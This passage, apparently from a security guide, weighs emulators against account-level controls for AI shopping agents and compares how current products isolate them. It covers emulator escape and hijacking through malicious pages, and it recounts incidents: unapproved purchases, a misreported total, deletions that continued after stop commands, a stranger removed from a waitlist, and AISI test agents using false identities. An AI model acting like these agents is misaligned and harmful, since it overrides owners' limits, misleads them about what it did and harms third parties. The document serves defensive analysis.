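Most of the damage in the study was to apps and accounts inside the phone. The clearest threat to the laptop came from MuMu. When a user installed an app from a file on Windows, MuMu shared the whole folder that held the file and gave every app on the phone access to it. If the file was in the Downloads folder, a malicious app could access everything else there, perhaps including a tax return. Users can avoid this by installing apps from a folder that contains nothing else, or from inside the phone.

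The flaws came from features that the makers had added to Android, not from VirtualBox, the virtual machine software that most of these products run on. The study is therefore good evidence about carelessly designed channels between the emulator and the computer, but it provides little evidence about how hard it is to break out of a virtual machine.

MuMu's maker confirmed the flaws and planned to release patches. BlueStacks and LDPlayer also responded positively to Xu and colleagues. The results are five years old, so current versions may be safer, but a user would need to test them to know.

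The researchers left out developer emulators such as Google's because these usually run a single app and hold no private information. They added that the security of such emulators needs to be examined when ordinary people use them. Running an agent that shops with a real account in Google's emulator is one such use.

### Mistakes, hijacking and deliberate escape

An agent is unlikely to reach the laptop by mistake, even with Google's default settings. It has no reason to open 10.0.2.2 while buying eggs, and it won't guess a console token by accident. Accidental damage is more likely to come through a shared clipboard or an online drive that syncs with the laptop.

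A hijacked agent can act on what the attacker knows. Because the address 10.0.2.2 is the same in every standard copy of Google's emulator, an attacker could use a malicious web page to make the agent open it without knowing anything about the owner's laptop. The attacker would still have to guess which programs were running there. Closing the channels works well against an attack written for thousands of strangers, because such an attack depends on common settings. Such an attacker would probably try to misuse the shop account first, because the agent can already reach it.

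An agent that deliberately seeks a way out is more dangerous. It might do so because someone told it to, or because the emulator prevented it from completing a task. It could search for open ports, write programs inside the phone, and try a new approach whenever one failed. The owner would have to assume it would find any channel she had overlooked.

The agent might also find a previously unknown flaw. Escapes from virtual machines have occurred, and AI systems now help people find the kinds of flaws that allow them. Google has cut its rewards for Android and Chrome flaws that AI makes easier to find, according to Fixed Intel's *Google now offers up to $1.5 million for some Android exploits*, a summary of a news report. That change doesn't concern virtual machines, but similar methods could presumably help find flaws in their code too.

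The chance of escape through an unknown flaw is

P(escape) = P(a usable flaw exists) × P(the agent finds and uses it, if it exists).

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance the emulator has a usable flaw in a particular year. If the flaw exists, the chance that an agent that only makes mistakes will exploit it is close to zero. If that chance is 0.5% for a hijacked agent, its overall chance of escape is 0.1%. If it is 25% for a capable agent that actively searches for flaws, the overall chance is 5%, or 50 times as high. The same emulator can therefore be adequate for one agent and inadequate for another.

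Updating the emulator lowers the chance that it has a usable flaw. Limiting the agent's steps and its ability to run its own code in the guest makes a flaw harder to find. Loading a clean snapshot removes programs the agent has written, but not flaws in the emulator. If the harness keeps the old conversation, the agent can resume its search where it stopped, so the owner should start a new conversation with each reset.

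Running the emulator inside another virtual machine adds a second barrier. An agent that escaped from the phone would reach the harness and its key to the model service, but not the tax returns. But if both barriers use QEMU, one flaw might defeat both. When a guest has direct access to a hardware device, certain flaws let an inner guest affect the outermost QEMU process, and the QEMU project doesn't currently treat these as security bugs. Using different software for the two barriers, and giving neither direct access to hardware, reduces these risks.

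A determined agent may be able to reach the computer through the harness without escaping from the virtual machine. If the harness accepts commands outside the permitted list, as Schmid's script does, exploiting that could be much easier than finding a new flaw in QEMU. If the owner has reason to think an agent might search for a way out, a rented device is a better choice than an emulator on her laptop, provided the harness doesn't run on the laptop either.

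## What harm can an agent do without leaving the emulator?

The fourth premise of the safety case, that the emulated phone holds nothing valuable and can do no harm over the network, fails once the owner signs in to the shop, because the agent can then spend her money. If she also adds her mail, chat and online drive, it can write to her friends, delete her files and reveal her private information. Restoring a snapshot of the emulator can't undo these actions, because they take effect on other companies' servers.

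### From the tap to the delivery

Suppose the cart holds milk and eggs, and the agent taps "Place order" without asking her first.

1. The harness sends the tap to the emulated phone through ADB, and Android passes it to the shop's app.
2. The app puts together an order containing the cart, the delivery address and a token, which is a string of characters the shop issued when she signed in.
3. The emulated phone sends the order through its virtual network adapter, and the laptop forwards it to the internet like any other traffic.
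4. The shop's server checks the token, records the order and charges the saved card.
5. The server sends a confirmation, and the app shows a thank-you page.

Closing the emulator helps only if she does it before the order leaves the laptop in step 3. The shop has no reason to doubt the order, because it receives the same token as if she had tapped the button herself. Loading a snapshot afterwards can make things worse. If the harness repeats the errand on the restored phone, the agent may have no record of the first order and place a second one.

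Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes much the same experience with OpenAI's Operator in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and signed it in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, but that shop had a $20 minimum order. It moved on to Instacart, a delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had asked only for a search, and he learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

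OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and should have asked for confirmation. An emulator would have made no difference. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that the agent worked in a remote browser, so it was already separate from Fowler's computer. It could spend his money because he had signed it in to an account with a saved card.

### Getting the money back

Since a reset can't cancel the order, the owner depends on the shop and her bank. Several American banks have recently made clear that they don't want to pay for an agent's mistakes. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists four banks that acted in October 2026. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab don't let outside agents log in and move customers' money. Wells Fargo permits agents at the customer's risk. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, and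 under JPMorgan's from January 2027, anything the agent does counts as authorised by the customer. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers accept the new terms if they keep using the bank's online services after 24 November 2026.

The banks are doing this because they can't tell an agent from a customer when it logs in with the customer's password, and they have no separate record of what the agent did. The new terms are not evidence that agents are taking money from accounts, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

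These terms cover agents that log in to a bank, but the grocery agent logs in only to a shop. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, expects the owner to have trouble in that case too. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, he says that banks hold customers responsible for purchases by an agent they have authorised, and that American Express is the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect ones.

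Better records may help establish what happened. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant received before a payment, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't help a customer whose agent buys something without approval.

### How a deletion reaches the laptop

Suppose the owner keeps her photographs in a laptop folder that syncs with an online drive, and signs in to the same drive on the emulated phone. The agent runs short of storage while installing an app and deletes a large folder called "2019".

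The drive's app sends a deletion request to the company's server, with a token like the one the shop uses. The server marks the folder as deleted and adds the deletion to its list of changes. On the real laptop, the owner's own sync program checks that list as part of its normal operation. It finds the deletion and removes the laptop's copy of the folder, including the photographs, to match the server.

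Synchronisation protects her files if her laptop breaks, but not if the agent deletes them, because it copies deletions too. Many services keep deleted files in an online bin for a few weeks, so she can recover them if she notices in time. But the agent may be able to empty the bin with the same login. She can avoid the loss by keeping a backup that this login can't reach, such as an external disk that she unplugs. She could also give the agent a separate drive account and share only the folder it needs, with view-only access.

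PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost data in a similar way in April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder said that a coding agent deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider that stored both. This took nine seconds, and some rental firms could no longer find bookings for customers who were arriving to collect cars. The agent typed commands and didn't use a screen, but in either case a backup offers little protection if the agent has permission to delete it.

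### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads AI alignment work at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to get her approval before acting. It started deleting messages anyway and ignored her commands to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down. Accounts differ on how much damage it did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that messages were disappearing.

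Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when it shortened the earlier conversation to save space. Chen and colleagues had warned that summaries could drop constraints this way.

If OpenClaw had used her mail app on an emulated phone, the deletions would still have reached the mail server. The emulator would have protected the other files on the Mac mini, but there is no report that they were in danger. Two other changes would have helped more. A login that let the agent read and sort messages but not delete them would have made her instruction unnecessary. With a stop button in the harness that she could press from her phone, she would not have had to run to the Mac mini.

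### Messages that nobody can take back

An owner can't undo an agent's disclosure of her address to a stranger, though she may be able to use a backup to restore a file it deleted. Meta's agent Muse gave a YouTuber's home address to a buyer while managing his online sales for a day, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Muse had also accepted a low offer and told the buyer that the seller was at home. The buyer drove half an hour and found nobody there.

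An agent with read-only access to an account can still reveal what is in it. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes a startup chief executive, Shane Mac, who gave one agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connected another to his company's chat service, Slack. A picture of his balances and household bills then appeared in a team chat. Mac said the agent had confused two chat groups with similar names. The read-only setting kept the agent from moving his money, but it still exposed his balances to colleagues because it also had a way to post messages.

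The risk to the emulated phone's owner therefore depends on the combination of accounts as well as on each account. If the phone has only her bank app, the agent and its developer can see her balance. If she adds a chat app, the agent can also send the balance to all her contacts.

### People who never agreed to any of this

An agent can also harm other people, who have no say in where it runs. *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that Andrew Bird, an Australian who works in AI, used OpenClaw with a Claude model to book gym classes. When he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent had already found that the gym's booking system checked users' permissions poorly. It removed the person at the top of the list, which Bird hadn't requested, and couldn't put them back when he told it to. Running the agent in a perfect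 emulator would not have prevented that person from losing their place.

The best-documented case of unsanctioned actions is in *Incident Report* (August 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

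The agents ran in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out. They didn't need to, because AISI had given them open internet access, mainly so they could download tools. This is close to the case where premises 1 to 3 hold and premise 4 fails.

The test conditions were far from ordinary use, however. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Some faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs for this kind of behaviour in real time.

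The overall rate of 8% therefore can't be applied to shopping errands. The rate also differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times. The runs weren't independent either, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Experts disagree about how much to conclude from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes that the agents went rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to expect a grocery agent to invent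 false identities. It is less convincing for the gym incident, where an agent given a mundane request still harmed a stranger, though that is a single case.

### Ten incidents, of which four remain

An invented example shows how much an emulator can do about all this. Suppose the owner gives her agent 1,000 tasks, 1% of them cause harm, and 60% of the harmful ones damage the laptop. The others damage her accounts or other people. If N is the number of tasks, h the harmful share, s the share of harmful tasks that strike the host and b the share of those that the emulator blocks, then

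remaining incidents = N × h × (1 − s × b).

Without an emulator, b is 0 and there are ten incidents. With a perfect one, b is 1 and there are four:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.6 × 1) = 4.

If the emulator blocks 90% of the damage to the laptop, 4.6 incidents remain, of which 0.6 affect the laptop and 4 affect accounts or other people. A perfect emulator would prevent only the 0.6, while halving the damage to accounts and other people would prevent 2. Once the emulator is reasonably good, she gains more by protecting the accounts.

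Counting incidents may also overstate how much harm the emulator prevents. If an incident outside the laptop does twice as much harm on average as one on the laptop, total harm falls from 14 units to 8, a reduction of 43% rather than 60%.

But the example assumes that the agent has the same accounts in both places. Her laptop's browser is already signed in to her mail, her shops and her online drive. A new emulated phone isn't signed in to anything, and because she has to add each account herself, it's easier to leave some out. If she adds only the shop, the agent can't delete her email or post her bank balance, and fewer than four incidents may remain.

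### Giving the agent less to lose

The simplest remedy is to open separate accounts for the agent. With its own shop account, it can't reach her saved cards, and with its own email address, it can't delete her inbox. The drawbacks are mostly inconveniences. The new shop account has no order history, so the agent can't look up which eggs she usually buys, and she may lose her loyalty discounts. Her friends would receive messages from an address they don't know, and she would have to forward any email the agent needed.

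*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents such as OpenClaw attract attackers because they need the user's logins, files and keys to act for the user. It recommends the principle of least privilege from operating systems, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. It also warns that safety rules written into an agent's instructions only guide the model, and that later text can override them. Restricting the account's permissions avoids this weakness.

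A spending limit caps the loss even when other safeguards fail. Painter recommends a dedicated bank account with a small balance and instant alerts. If the account holds $60, the agent can't normally spend more than that from it, whether it misreads a price or follows a stranger's instructions. The limit is most useful when it is close to the expected price of the errand. Fowler's $31.43 egg purchase would have gone through under a $50 limit but probably not under a $20 one. A tight limit also blocks legitimate orders when prices or fees rise, so the owner has to add money and start again. Alerts help her react quickly, but they arrive after the purchase.

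A limit on one card also doesn't restrict other ways to pay. Mint describes a woman whose agent, made by the startup Instinct, sent her a link to approve the purchase of a bikini. She says she never approved it, but the agent bought it. The approval step applied only to credit cards, and the agent had paid with store credit from an earlier return. She couldn't cancel the order.

Short-lived credentials are logins that stop working after a set time, perhaps an hour. They limit the harm from a stolen login or an old snapshot, because the login soon expires. They do little about mistakes during the errand, because those can happen before the login expires. Operator bought the eggs in under ten minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The owner also has to sign in again for every errand, and many shops don't let customers choose how long a login lasts. If the shop has a button to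 sign out of all devices, she can press it after each errand for much the same effect.

A list of permitted sites, enforced by a proxy, would keep the agent from following a link to a malicious page or uploading files to an unfamiliar service. The list takes some effort to maintain, because a shop's app may load pictures, maps and payment pages from a dozen other addresses, and the app can stop working when one of them changes. The list also can't prevent harm on a site it permits, such as Instacart, which would have been on Fowler's list. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its exercises, but a site that agents need for downloads may also let them post messages, and a control based only on the address would have to permit both or neither.

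### Who presses the last button?

Asking for confirmation before an irreversible action suits the grocery errand, but it is hard to make sure that the agent can't skip this step. Operator didn't ask Fowler for confirmation, the Instinct agent's approval link didn't cover store credit, and OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction. OpenAI's later agent mode in ChatGPT asks before making purchases and is trained to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Such training helps, but the model still determines whether the user is asked.

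A harness could enforce the rule, but it has trouble detecting when the rule applies if the agent works through a screen. It receives only a tap and two coordinates, so a tap on "Place order" looks the same as a tap on "Add to cart". To tell them apart, the harness would have to read the screen itself or rely on the model's description of what it is doing. With an API, placing an order is a separate command that the harness can hold back.

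The owner can get around this by keeping the payment step out of the agent's reach. She removes the saved card and any store credit from the shop account, and lets the agent fill the cart on the emulated phone. She then opens the same account on her own phone, checks the cart and enters her card details without saving them. The shop's server syncs the cart to her phone, in the same way that deletions spread between devices. If the agent taps "Place order" too early, the shop asks for a card that the agent doesn't have. Some shops accept payment on delivery, and she would have to turn that off too. Banks may eventually add a similar check. Bank of America's chief executive said in October that the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK.

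If the user has to type in her card details, that takes a minute or so, and the agent can't finish the errand while she is asleep. Asking her to confirm more kinds of action adds more delays. Google's built-in policies also cover legal terms and cookie notices, so a cautious agent may stop to ask her before it has even found the item she wants. Too many requests can also lead her to approve them carelessly, so it makes sense to reserve confirmation for payments, messages to other people and deletions, and to use restricted accounts for the rest.

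### Does feeling protected make people careless?

An emulator could do harm indirectly by making the owner overconfident. If she is told that the agent runs in a safe environment, she might sign in to her bank, turn off confirmations and stop watching the agent. Researchers use the term "risk compensation" for similar behavior, such as driving faster in a safer car.

In the example above, the emulator prevents six of the ten incidents. The owner would lose this whole benefit if her extra confidence raised the number of other incidents from four to ten. If each of those did twice as much harm as an incident that damages the laptop, a rise from four to seven would be enough. Either increase seems possible for someone who goes from giving the agent one shop account to giving it a phone with her bank, mail and chat apps.

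The evidence that people behave this way with agents is thin. The closest case is Yue's, since she tried OpenClaw for weeks on a test inbox, a kind of protected environment, before connecting it to her real one. But she trusted the agent because it had worked well there, not because she thought something would contain its mistakes. Similarly, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved, but it doesn't blame the virtual machines for this.

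Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups the same agent and errands, telling only one group that the agent runs in an isolated phone, and counting the accounts each group connects and the confirmations it turns off. Until someone does this, we can only guess at the size of the effect, which may be small for people who understand what the emulator protects against. A product that describes its emulator simply as "safe" is more likely to cause the problem than one that warns on the sign-in screen that orders and messages will be real.

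## What does an emulator cost, and how do current products isolate agents?

An emulated phone protects the user's files mostly by not containing them, which is also its main drawback. The agent can't attach a document from the user's laptop or use their shopping account until the user supplies them. Some apps won't run on an emulator, and iPhone apps are largely unavailable. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly avoid these drawbacks by letting their agents work with the user's real apps and files, but this gives up much of the protection.

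### What the owner has to supply

Before the first errand, she has to install the shop app, sign in and enter her address. She needs a Google account to get the app from Google Play. If she uses her own, the agent may also be able to open her Gmail and online drive, so a separate account is safer. If the shop texts her a login code, it goes to her real phone, and she has to type it into the emulated one.

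Sign-in time matters most for short errands. Suppose ordering groceries by hand takes six minutes. With an agent, the user spends one minute checking the cart and paying, plus another two signing in if the agent runs on a freshly reset emulator. The agent then saves five minutes on a phone that is already signed in, but only three on the emulator. If an errand takes two minutes by hand, using the emulator would take the user a minute longer.

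The laptop also needs room for a second operating system. Freestyle gives its emulated phone 2,048 MB of memory, a quarter of the memory in an 8 GB laptop, and the emulator itself needs some too. The Android system image takes several gigabytes of disk space. Android took about a minute to start on Freestyle's machines, which had hardware acceleration. A laptop without it would take much longer.

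An owner who needs an iPhone app has fewer options. Apple gives developers a simulator that imitates an iPhone on a Mac, but it runs only apps compiled for the simulator. The App Store distributes apps compiled for real devices, so she can't download her shop's iPhone app and run it there. In one example from Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude opens a phone simulator to look for problems in an app the user developed. OpenAI suggests a similar use for its Codex agent, and neither example involves an app from a shop or bank.

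### How an app recognises an emulator

Android apps can check whether they are running on a genuine phone through Play Integrity, a Google service. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists emulated environments among the threats it helps developers detect. The check works roughly like this:

1. The app requests a verdict on the device, for example when the customer signs in or makes a payment.
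2. The phone produces a signed record of how it started. The record shows whether the bootloader, the program that starts Android, is locked and whether Android passed its own checks. The signature depends on a key that Google has provided in a protected part of the phone's hardware. This is called key attestation.
3. Google's servers evaluate the evidence and return a verdict.
4. The app's own server reads the verdict and decides what to do.

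An emulator can imitate the protected hardware, but it has no such key, so it can't produce a signature that Google accepts. Google tightened the rules in May 2025 for devices with Android 13 or later, as Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains:

| Verdict | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | Key attestation from a physical device, even one with an unlocked bootloader |
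| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates to every part of the system within the last year |
| Virtual | Google Play Games on PC, Google's program for playing Android games on a computer |

According to Google, an emulator that fails the checks gets a blank verdict. Google currently reserves the virtual verdict for its own games program, so it doesn't help the owner.

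Each app's developer decides how to respond when a device fails a Play Integrity check. The developer might refuse service, ask for extra proof of identity or simply record the result. Some banking and payment apps refuse to run on devices that fail, while a grocery app may still run. Elliott and Lynch (2025), who manage Android products at Google, name Uber, Stripe and Paytm among the companies that use Play Integrity, but they don't explain how each company treats an emulator. The owner has to try the app to find out. An errand that works today may still fail next week, because the developer can change the rule on its server without updating the app.

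If the shop's app refuses to run, its website may still work in the emulated phone's browser, because Play Integrity is a service for apps. A spare phone is another option, but an old one may fail the strictest check. Google estimated that requiring a recent security update would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%.

These refusals also have a benefit, because the apps most likely to reject an emulator handle money, and it is usually better to keep the agent away from those.

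### Android's Computer Control

Google's alternative lets an assistant operate the apps already on the owner's phone, so she doesn't have to install or sign in to anything again. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the process:

1. The phone's manufacturer preinstalls an assistant that holds a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL.
2. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which it will use one after another. Android allows only one session at a time.
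3. Android displays a dialog asking the owner to let the assistant automate those apps.
4. If she agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, much as if it were casting them to another screen. The assistant captures the screen and sends taps, swipes and text.
5. The assistant can hand control to the owner, for example to confirm a payment, and she can also take over herself.

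An ordinary app can't get the permission just by requesting it. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature* (2025) reports, from an analysis of Android's code, that an app must be signed with a certificate on a list built into the operating system. A malicious app downloaded from a web page therefore shouldn't be able to use Computer Control, but a developer's script like Schmid's can't use it either.

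The same analysis found a second display that mirrors the first one. The owner can watch, tap and resize the window there without restarting the automated app. The assistant's display can stay active while the phone is locked, but the owner has to unlock the phone before a session starts. These details come from a test version of Android 16, so the finished feature may differ.

The virtual display keeps the agent's screen out of the owner's way, but it doesn't separate the agent from her data. The shop app is the copy she already uses, with her login and saved details, and it runs on the phone's own kernel. If she lets the assistant use her gallery app and it deletes an album, the album disappears from her real phone, and there is no snapshot to restore. Google calls the arrangement an "on-device virtual phone environment", which could easily make her think it is an emulator.

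Computer Control protects the user mainly by limiting which apps the agent can use. According to Android Authority, the system can stop an agent from opening or operating apps that aren't part of its session, so an agent shopping for eggs shouldn't be able to open the user's bank app. An emulator generally lets the agent open every app on the emulated phone, but that phone contains only what the user has put there.

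This limit can't prevent harm within the permitted apps or between them. Google's list of possible attacks on Gemini includes sending messages, changing a delivery address and placing an order without confirmation.

Except for anything that syncs between the two devices, the files on her laptop are at least as safe with Computer Control as with an emulator, because the agent works on the phone instead. But the phone is a real device, not an emulated one, and may hold data she cares about just as much.

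### Gemini's errands in practice

In February 2026, Google (2026) limited the first preview of Gemini's screen automation to the United States and Korea. In May, Google (2026) announced an expansion to more kinds of apps and to foldable phones, watches, cars and XR glasses. In August, Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still listed Computer Control, the framework for other assistants, as an upcoming feature.

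*Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026), published on 27 November, describes a hands-on test of the feature, which Google had just brought to that phone in India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Singh asked Gemini to find Uber rides to the airport and check whether prices were unusually high. Gemini listed the available options with their prices and reported no surge pricing. It also added groceries to a cart on Blinkit, an Indian delivery service, and repeated an old coffee order on Zomato, though these errands took some back-and-forth.

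Singh had to grant permission for each app through a pop-up. He could watch Gemini work in a small window and stop it at any time, and Gemini left the final payment to him. The test shows what an ordinary errand is like, but a test by one reviewer on three apps can't establish a success rate or show that the payment step always works.

Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*, a report on Google's May announcement, says the user must confirm any purchase. Google's help page is more cautious, saying only that Gemini "may" pause and ask the user to take over for passwords, payment details and final transactions. The page also makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases.

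The cautious version is probably more accurate. In Computer Control's published design, the assistant decides when to hand over control, and Android doesn't block a tap just because it lands on "Place order". An owner who wants a stronger guarantee has to keep payment methods out of the shop account.

Stopping an errand also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Google warns that items may stay in her cart if she abandons an order before paying. Eggs left in the cart do little harm, but a changed delivery address would also remain, and she might not notice until her next order.

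### Desktop agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, can run in more than one place. It normally runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Cowork*. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, as it stood in November 2026, says that Anthropic saves the files Claude delivers to the user but doesn't keep other working files after the session. Claude can reach local files and apps only while the Claude app is open on the user's computer. If the user closes the app, the cloud session continues without that access.

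When Claude needs a program on the laptop, it works in the user's real apps. Anthropic acknowledges in its November documentation that this feature "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude first tries a direct connection to the service, then a browser, and uses the screen only if neither works. Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and Claude asks before using each app. Even so, if Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome when the user hasn't approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from viewing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from loading.

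Some Cowork sessions run locally and use a virtual machine for only part of the work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, commands and code written by Claude run in a Linux virtual machine. The program that manages the conversation runs directly on the computer, as do file edits in folders the user has connected. If the virtual machine fails to start, Claude can't run code but can still edit those files. The virtual machine therefore protects the computer from Claude's code, but only permission rules protect it from Claude's file edits. The newer version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud and has no local option.

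OpenAI's Codex also works in the user's real apps. Since April 2026 it has been able to operate Mac apps with its own cursor, and several agents can work at once while the user does something else, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). A month later OpenAI let users send tasks from a phone to a locked Mac (MacRumors, *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked*, 2026). This is convenient but encourages people to leave the agent unattended, though OpenAI advises them to stay present when a task involves payments, passwords or security settings.

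OpenAI's June 2026 documentation describes two sets of restrictions on Codex. A sandbox covers its commands and direct file edits. When Codex works through another app, the main limit is whether the user has approved that app. The sandbox might stop Codex from deleting a file with a command, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from opening the file in a word processor, deleting its contents and saving it. If the user approves her browser, Codex can act on any site where she is signed in. OpenAI does block Codex from operating terminal apps through the screen, logging in as an administrator or approving macOS security prompts.

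OpenAI recommends that developers who build their own agents run them in an isolated browser or virtual machine, with a list of permitted sites and actions. OpenAI doesn't use this setup when Codex operates the user's Mac, presumably because an empty virtual machine would be of little use to someone who wants help with their own programs.

Microsoft's approach falls between these two. In November 2025 it began offering Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows (Microsoft, *Copilot on Windows*, 2025). The agent works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It has its own standard account, without administrator rights (Microsoft, *Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). Both features are off by default.

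The separate account keeps the agent out of most of the user's profile, and that should include her browser's saved logins. But the agent can ask to read and change files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated in December, explains that the user can always allow access, decide each time or never allow it. Most people keep the files they would least like to lose, such as tax returns and photographs, in these folders, and an agent with access can delete them.

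Microsoft says the separate session is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox. But the session shares the computer's Windows kernel, so it protects less well against hostile code. It also has no snapshots, so it can't restore a deleted photograph.

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub chose the simpler arrangement for a later product. On 1 October 2026 it released a preview that lets its Copilot agent operate desktop apps on Macs and Windows computers, with approval for each app (GitHub, 2026). In one of GitHub's examples, Copilot completes an expense report in Safari.

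Approving an app gives an agent access to much more on a desktop than on a phone. A shop's phone app usually contains one account, while a desktop browser may be signed in to the shop, the user's mail and her bank at once. A desktop file manager can open almost all her files. Per-app permission can therefore restrict an agent fairly tightly in Computer Control but only very loosely in Codex or Claude.

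### What each product can reach and restore

The dates in this table are the documentation's dates, and the last column is partly inferred from where each product stores its changes.

| Product | Where it works | Data within reach | What a reset restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android emulator | Guest on the laptop | Whatever the owner adds | The emulated phone, from a snapshot |
| Gemini screen automation (June 2026) | The owner's phone, on a background display | Permitted apps, with their data and logins | Nothing |
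| Claude Cowork in the cloud (November 2026) | Anthropic's servers | Files and services the user connects | The working environment, but not connected files or services |
| Claude computer use (November 2026) | The user's own desktop | Approved apps and anything visible in them | Nothing |
| Claude Cowork run locally (undated) | Code in a virtual machine, file edits on the computer | Connected folders | At most the virtual machine |
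| OpenAI Codex (June 2026) | The user's own desktop | Approved apps, including a signed-in browser | Nothing |
| Microsoft agent workspace (December 2025) | A separate Windows session | Six personal folders with consent, and apps installed for all users | No personal files |
| GitHub Copilot (October 2026) | The user's own desktop | Approved apps | Nothing |

"Nothing" means that ending the session does not restore anything, though the user may still be able to undo a change in the app or recover a file from a backup.

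Products that can use a person's data immediately generally can't restore it. An agent that edits someone's real spreadsheet is useful because its changes take effect there, but its mistakes do too. An emulator can safely discard the agent's changes because nothing else depends on them.

How much a user gives up by isolating the agent this way depends on the errand. For groceries, the agent needs one account and no personal files, so she gives up little by using an emulator. An expense claim might need receipts from her email, a spreadsheet from her laptop and her employer's website. She would have to copy the spreadsheet into the emulator and sign in to both services there. The agent could then misuse most of the data it could have misused on her desktop in the same errand, although the rest of her laptop would still be protected.

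Copying files can preserve part of the benefit. She gives the agent a copy of the spreadsheet and replaces the original only after checking the finished version. Cowork's cloud sessions can work similarly when the user uploads a file and gets a new one back. Working on a copy takes more effort than letting the agent edit the original, especially if she changes the spreadsheet herself in the meantime. It also protects the original from damage but doesn't prevent its contents from leaking.
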